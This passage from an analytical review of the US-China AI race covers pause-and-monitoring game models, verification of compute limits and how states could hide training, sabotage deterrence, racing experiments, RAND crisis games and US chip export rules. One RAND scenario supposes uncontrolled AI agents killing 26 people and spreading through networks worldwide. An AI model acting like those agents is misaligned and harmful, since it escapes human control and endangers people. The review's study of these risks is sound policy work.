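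If these values are roughly right, a leader has some room to hold back alone. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause lowers that to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause. A mutual pause is better mainly because it can last longer. The chance falls to 7 per cent if both pause for 24 months and to 2.3 per cent if they pause for 36. But these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from its rival's systems. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent for a race.

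A slowdown can also make catastrophe more likely. When only the leader obeys a ceiling on monthly risk, the global chance rises from 80 to 97 per cent, even though the leader's own systems become safer. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the unrestrained follower catches up then.

### Why the response window shrinks

If both countries stop capability research but go on building data centres, the gap between them stays fixed while their research capacity grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts to cheat in month 24 has the same models as on the first day but four times the research capacity, so it needs 5.74 months to catch up instead of 12. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would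 be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months.

How long the agreement can last depends on what monitoring costs. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time, because the rival resumes development too. If q is the chance that the rival finds out in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q. Once q reaches 32 per cent, this is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement.

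Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of a finding within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, mw must be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m cannexceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that limit, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

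| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth. Month 18.9 is therefore the latest point at which cooperation could hold in this example, though it could fail sooner because mutual racing is also an equilibrium throughout.

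The standard for deterrence is also low. A 32 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A government worried about its survival might want better odds. A 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time at the start of the pause would require an m of 0.19, more than three times the most either country would accept. The highest m they would accept gives a 49 per cent chance.

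### What moves the date

The date depends heavily on the inputs, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption of the main example.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The injured country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
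| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never, even at the start |

The result for cheaper monitoring stops at 31.8 because the example pause lasts 36 months, and by then the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Gan uses the physical part of the model to estimate that matched safety research cuts the risk under a 36-month pause by about a third. That raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring.

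All of these dates come from a scenario. The AI Futures Project's targets are judgements, and Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Those payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while the rest of the model assumes 80 per cent. With the scenario's own risks, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than answer a violation, so its threat to restart is not credible. Greater danger therefore does not always make an agreement easier to keep. If the risk from racing is only 28 per cent, the threat is credible, but the agreement is worth much less and cooperation ends almost at once, at month 0.1.

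The follower's incentive to cheat also depends on what counts as a decisive lead. A follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader within a year. But if the leader restarted on schedule after 36 months, it would still reach the final level of capability first, because its research is much faster. This follower therefore has little reason to cheat unless it can use a temporary lead, for example to attack or coerce its rival.

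The conclusion that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, but it also depends on compute continuing to grow. An agreement that stopped both countries from installing new chips would remove the cause of the shrinking, which would matter most for long pauses. The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, calls for the United States and China to pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. According to Semafor, the group is advocating this pause, whereas last year it only made a prediction. A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in the main example could last. The nuclear arms treaty START, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats as perhaps the closest precedent, was to run for 15 years.

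### What export controls could add

Slowing the follower's research or its access to the leader's knowledge lengthens the time it needs to catch up. This is the best theoretical case for export controls. Gan compares three changes, using cuts in the follower's research to represent hardware restrictions and cuts in diffusion to represent better protection of algorithms.

| Change | Catch-up time (months) | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses alone for as long as it can |
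|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
| Follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 | 18% |

The gains from hardware restrictions are modest. Research speed in this model rises only with the square root of compute, so slowing the follower's research by 25 per cent requires removing about 44 per cent of its research compute, which adds a month and a half to its catch-up time. Controls may be worth more for preventing the follower from catching up faster. If the follower relied on its own research for about 60 per cent of its progress instead of 19 per cent, it would catch up in 7.6 months. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, despite starting six months behind. A policy that keeps the follower dependent on diffusion therefore protects a much longer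 window than the table suggests.

A follower that expects to lose a race gains less from an agreement that freezes its inferior position, an opposing effect that the model does not connect to controls. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control over the future after a race, instead of half, the window needed for cooperation rises from 6.89 to 8.94 months, and the last month in which cooperation is possible falls from 18.9 to 10.8. The roughly two months added to the needed window exceed the month and a half gained by slowing the follower's research. Controls that lengthen the window could therefore shorten the agreement if they also made the leader more confident of winning.

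Even without this effect, extra time allows for an agreement but does not guarantee one, because the leader can use it to extend its lead instead. Gan also leaves out the cost and feasibility of the restrictions.

### What inspectors would have to check

Most proposals to limit frontier AI would have inspectors check for large training runs. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, and at the frontier it uses many thousands of chips. An agreement would ideally ban dangerous systems themselves, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that nobody understands the dangers well enough to define such a ban.

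That leaves three things to verify: that new chips go only to monitored data centres, that monitored data centres do not carry out forbidden training, and that no large data centre is hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals under these headings and examines where each would fail.

New chips are the easiest part of an agreement to monitor because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Governments could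 introduce all of these checks in about a year. They are designed to enforce export controls, but they could also help monitor an agreement.

Monitored data centres are harder to check, because inspectors must tell forbidden training from answering users' requests without learning the owner's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could use these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These could give much stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined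 state could get round them until engineers have solved a long list of research problems.

Sensors show promise but can be evaded. In a test reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the best evasion strategy escaped a day of monitoring at the power meter in 13 per cent of runs. As a fallback, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. This would work technically, but owners would lose useful computing wherever the verification technology fell short, and governments might refuse to sign.

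Hidden data centres are the weakest point. Satellites can detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because they need large, distinctive cooling equipment. One program that classifies sites found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

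Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Four of the eight proposals ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent efficiency, 10,000 of them would reach the strictest limit in three days and the loosest in about eight years. Inspectors therefore could not reliably find many of the training runs that a strict agreement would ban.

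Records of chip sales can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. *Introducing Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates more optimistically that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which today would leave about 300,000 missing. That may be enough to matter, because the follower in Gan's calibration does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, yet catches up in a year with the help of diffusion. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one is a share of the world's chips and the other a share of the leader's compute, and the missing chips would probably not all belong to one government. Scattering them would also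 make them hard to use. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Still, *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

Counting chips also fails to detect research that lets each chip do more. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs less compute and can be built at a smaller hidden site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on the research itself, which would mean monitoring scientists' work as well as machines. Gan holds the cost of monitoring constant, but if smaller sites become dangerous during a pause, monitoring will cost more just as inspectors have less time to find a violation. For the model's dates to hold, verification technology would have to improve faster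 than monitoring gets harder.

Some uses of AI may remain uninspected for political reasons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe resistance to detailed checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources. It leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare.

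Work on verification has begun, though mostly outside government. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. In November, American, Chinese and European researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which describes mechanisms that "vary in maturity" and calls for more testing.

### Sabotage instead of inspection

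A state that cannot inspect a rival's AI projects might threaten to wreck them instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence or risk losing control of it. The threatened power would respond first with espionage, then with covert sabotage such as corrupting a training run, then with open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort with missiles. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for a monopoly.

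The main attraction of this kind of deterrence is that it needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. Sabotage could also address a weakness in Gan's model, where the only response to a violation is to resume a dangerous race. A country that could disable the violator's project would have a safer response, which would make its threat to respond more credible.

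Unlike inspection, sabotage doesn't require the rival's consent, but it still requires the information that inspection would provide, since a state cannot disable a data centre it has not found. Sabotage therefore would not stop a covert project small enough to go undetected by satellites and spies.

Deterrence also requires each side to know what would provoke an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three conditions: red lines that others can monitor, the ability to carry out the threat, and the will to do it. All three are doubtful. Research on a better algorithm has no obvious threshold, governments may be too slow to develop the methods of sabotage, and leaders may not dare to use them. Security would also have to keep terrorists from stealing a model while still letting a rival government in. Secret sabotage may fail as a warning, because the target may attribute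 a disappointing result to chance. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when the software has no faults, which helps conceal many cyberattacks.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing, but they count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. If governments believe that the first to build AGI will dominate the others, they have a reason to attack before a rival builds it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to limit this danger by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and promising not to fortify them. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data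 centre that is only serving customers. Each of these measures requires some of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

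## Experiments and surveys on racing

The models in the last two sections assume that each side compares its payoffs and picks the better option. Real people may instead copy a rival out of habit, or take chances because they hate to lose. Experiments, strategy exercises and surveys test such reactions more directly, though participants are rarely those who would decide for a government.

### A race between paired players

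In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and gave each the role of a company competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward one step, and an Unsafe move one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

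Players also earned a few points in each round. The table gives A's points first.

| Points per round | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Playing Unsafe carried a risk only at the end of the race, and only for a player who won or tied. That player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything he or she had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of ending with nothing.

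A single round of this game is what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Playing Unsafe earns a player more points whatever the other player does, as defecting does in a prisoner's dilemma. But in a prisoner's dilemma both players would do better if they both cooperated, while here they would do worse if they both played Safe, earning 1 point each instead of 2.

The risk of a setback changes the game over a whole race. The table shows the average total for each combination of courses if each player had to pick one and stick to it. The totals are calculated from the experiment's rules, and the last column applies the trust formula from the section on game models.

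| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Safe alone | Trust needed to play Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% |

The game is still Deadlock when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, and it is a stag hunt when the maximum is 60 or 90 per cent. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum were between about 13 and 51 per cent, so none of the three groups played one.

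In the actual experiment, players could change course every round, which makes Unsafe more tempting. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who makes that move has a 10 per cent chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other.

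### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

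The level of risk may have mattered so little partly because a single Unsafe move could put a player slightly ahead while adding little risk, even in the 90 per cent group. That cannot be the whole reason, because most players chose Unsafe much more often than they needed to get ahead.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions and a revised model suggested that a lower risk would produce a clearer contrast. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). The groups also differed in other ways, including nationality, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In the main regressions, which adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk,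 the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer significant.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one of the simpler regressions, an opponent's Unsafe move raises a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. But two risk-prone players would produce some of this pattern even if they ignored each other. The researchers' preregistered model accounts for this by allowing each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that model, the link is weaker and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

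The finding is nonetheless plausible, because players in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments commonly copy the other side's last move. It also leaves room for cooperation, since a player who answers Unsafe with Unsafe may also answer Safe with Safe. Reciprocal agreements between states depend on the same behavior.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. In the simpler regression, players who were *ahead* chose Unsafe slightly more often. In a fuller regression, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and this link is statistically significant only if the regression also includes each player's first move (p = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates are reversed, with leaders more inclined to choose Unsafe again. Position is also hard to separate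 from past behaviour, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe.

Every participant competed against a rival for the same prize. Without a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot show that competition made people more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment did not vary that pressure.

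They also built a model in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. When imitation is strong, the model predicts that players almost never choose Unsafe at the highest risk, but the real players chose it more than half the time. The model comes close to the real results only when imitation is weak and players often try strategies at random.

The players' situation was very different from that of governments. Their bonus could not exceed £5, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A player could even do better by losing. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who starts Safe and then copies a rival who always plays Unsafe finishes half a step behind but keeps 16.6 points for certain. The rival wins but expects only 11.8 points because of the setback risk. If the danger from AI is global, falling behind a reckless developer does not protect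 a country in this way. The experiment leaves out this shared danger, which gives rival states a reason to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's part of the work.

### Officials and experts in a simulated crisis

Strategy exercises involve people who know the subject, including some who have held office. RAND's Infinite Potential series has run 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team. In a typical two-hour session, participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a course of action to the president.

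One scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is an AI race. Six groups first learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for direct support.

Participants' recommendations depended on which danger they thought was greater. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an entente with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

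This division matches the RAND game model described earlier, in which the decision depends on whether the gain from being first exceeds the shared danger. The participants had the same briefing but valued the gain and the danger differently. But the model also implies that a country should never hold back against a rival that it knows will accelerate, and when the scenario opens, China has already chosen to accelerate. The participants who wanted an entente must have thought that China's decision could still be negotiated.

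The groups also questioned whether a 12-month Chinese timetable was credible and whether the company had really built what it claimed. They wanted the government to be able to verify what it was told quickly. The American missile build-up that followed Khrushchev's boast shows what can happen when a government cannot check such claims.

A second scenario, about a disaster rather than a race, produced a stronger case for working with China. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

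The players' attitude to China depended almost entirely on who they thought was to blame:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, if possible with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks |

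The players thought a country could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while sharing the defence of its networks with it. Cooperation was therefore possible only once they were sure that the threat was common to both countries. The scenario gave them that certainty after a week, but a real government might wait longer. Players in every session asked for better ways to trace an attack.

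Only 17 of the 50 players in the four sessions were current or former members of the US government, and 11 of those sat in a single session. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All of them played Americans. They could say when they would cooperate with China but could not show whether China would respond in kind, so the exercises provide no estimate of p, the chance that the rival holds back.

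### The designers' part in the outcome

Other exercises divide the players into competing teams. In role-play sessions that later became a game called Intelligence Rising, the organisers found that a good outcome for all players often required cooperation on safety and some limits on destabilising uses of AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) reports that players could sometimes overlook earlier espionage, sabotage or poaching of staff when a common threat appeared. However, many players had some idea of what an American president cares about but not of what the head of an AI laboratory cares about.

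A game's finding that cooperation was necessary depends partly on its rules, because the organisers decide how dangerous the technology is. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* gives an example from a later session in Paris, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the home of TSMC. The team's decision is evidence of how such people think under pressure, but the higher risk of invasion is only the moderator's judgement. A moderator who expected China to react by building its own chip factories would have announced something else.

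A handful of sessions also cannot show how often a government would choose restraint. Human players are idiosyncratic, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, and running a game several times averages out only some of the differences between them. Exercises are better at showing which beliefs a decision depends on. In RAND's two scenarios, these were beliefs about the value of being first, how severe the danger was and who the attacker was.

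### Language models in the same games

Researchers have also given race-like choices to AI models. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, each based on one of six standard games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival makes the same choice. In 39 per cent of cases, the models did not choose the option that was best for both sides together.

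Cooperation rates varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative option 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 per cent of the stag hunts. Four other models also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemmas, although a self-interested player has more reason to cooperate in a stag hunt.

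These results describe the models and how their developers trained them, not what a government would do. They would still matter to a government that asked a model for advice, because the answer could depend on which company's model it used. Changing the rules, such as by bringing in a mediator, improved the outcomes by up to 31 per cent.

### What researchers and the public believe

If beliefs about danger decide who wants to race, it matters how widely people share them, and AI researchers' beliefs vary a great deal. The largest survey that Roussel and colleagues use for their game model has more than 2,700 respondents. Roughly half or more of them put the chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction below 10 per cent, and the rest put it at 10 per cent or higher. An earlier survey reported a 31 per cent risk of "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes, but that category is much wider,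 so the figure is not an estimate of catastrophe.

With a spread this wide, a government that wants to pause and one that wants to race could each find many qualified researchers to support it. Roussel and colleagues also warn of serious uncertainty about the models behind the surveys' predictions.

The American public appears to favour caution. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64 per cent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it has a stake in the result. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll dates from May 2023 and found only that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI poses risks to humanity, which someone can believe without wanting to delay its development.

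They use these polls, along with expert statements and government actions, to argue that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. The poll numbers do not establish a trend, because each comes from a different question. In 2023, YouGov found 43 per cent at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60 per cent of respondents supported a six-month pause in AI development. Comparing the 43 per cent with the later 64 per cent does not show that concern rose, because pollsters would have to ask the same question twice to measure a change.

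The wording matters even more for the race itself. "Should anyone build this before it is safe?" is a question about the world, while a government has to decide what its own country will do given what a rival does. Four questions would separate the possibilities:

| Question to an American respondent | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| Should the United States and China both hold back? | Whether the respondent sees any gain in mutual restraint |
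| If China holds back, should the United States do so too? | Yes fits a stag hunt, no fits a prisoner's dilemma |
| If China continues, should the United States hold back anyway? | Whether the respondent supports unilateral restraint |
| Would China keep an agreement? | How much trust the respondent has |

The 64 per cent figure comes closest to answering the first question. Agreement with the statement fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In either game, a respondent would want the United States to race if China did, and so could consistently support the institute's position while opposing a moratorium on American companies alone. The figure also does not measure what Americans expect of China or what people in China want, and an agreement between the two countries depends on both.

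Leaders may disregard public opinion. Less than a year after the institute published its poll, the Speaker of the House ruled out a moratorium because of competition with China. Voters who want caution may rank it below prices, jobs or national security when they choose a candidate, and politicians who expect this have little reason to fear ignoring them. China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, so even strong public support for restraint there would have less influence on which agreements the government accepted.

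## US chip controls and how computing power still reached China

A government that does not trust its rival to hold back can try to slow the rival down. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the chips and chipmaking equipment that Chinese companies can buy. Chinese developers have still obtained large amounts of computing power from American-designed chips, some through smuggling but much of it in ways that US rules did not prohibit.

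### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the chip controls. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, its destination, the buyer and the intended use.

The main measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The limit is lower for chips with high performance for their area, so that buyers cannot replace one large chip with several small ones.

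These restrictions would achieve little if China could easily make equivalent chips, so BIS also controls the tools for making them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more tools and to the high-bandwidth memory that supplies AI chips with data. A Chinese company might also design its own chips and hire a foreign factory to make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore sets out customer checks for contract manufacturers and chip packagers.

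Other restrictions apply to specific buyers, which are named on the Entity List. A company on the list can try to order through a subsidiary that is not. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on the list. Six weeks later it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The suspension came during a trade truce in which China also suspended new controls on rare earths.

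Since November 2023, a separate license requirement has covered advanced chips for any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. BIS had to confirm this in May 2026 because the rule changes of 2025 had confused the industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### Four years of changes

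| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds, more countries, and licences for Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere |
| December 2024 | Controls on more chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing, with import caps for many countries |
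| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, needs a licence |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restrictions, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent fee |
| November 2026 | Overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms need a licence |

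The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have restricted chip exports to many countries besides China. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a country such as Switzerland or Saudi Arabia could have imported chips with a combined total processing performance of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule four months after its publication.

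The H200 decision reversed the original policy more directly. Trump announced it on 8 December, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 and H100 have the same TPP, which is below the new ceiling. Under the Federal Register text, a manufacturer may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. Chinese buyers must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

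These conditions address an objection the Institute for Progress (IFP) raised to an earlier proposal to sell China a different chip. IFP argued that when chips are scarce, each one sold to China can mean one fewer for American customers. Even with the conditions, the H200 is still a significant concession. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

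### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100 chips could legally rent thousands of them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export because the customer received no hardware or software.

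BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access by controlling the chips inside the data centre. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that an overseas data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

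"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's work across connected buildings.

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. This applies whoever the final user is, unless the chips are for a company whose ultimate parent is American and the seller meets reporting requirements. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can therefore import chips without this licence, but it still needs the data-centre licence if it rents enough of them to a Chinese company.

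The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. Data centres already serving Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period does not apply to new chip sales. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise the details.

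The data-centre licence still has several gaps. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show users of a social media app. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs such systems and also trains large language models, so the data centre's operator would have to know which of the two its chips were being used for. A Chinese company could also rent just under 760 H100s in each of many unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training a frontier model but adequate for answering users' requests. And because the rule governs exports, it does not cover data centres inside the United States.

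### Buying early and designing below the threshold

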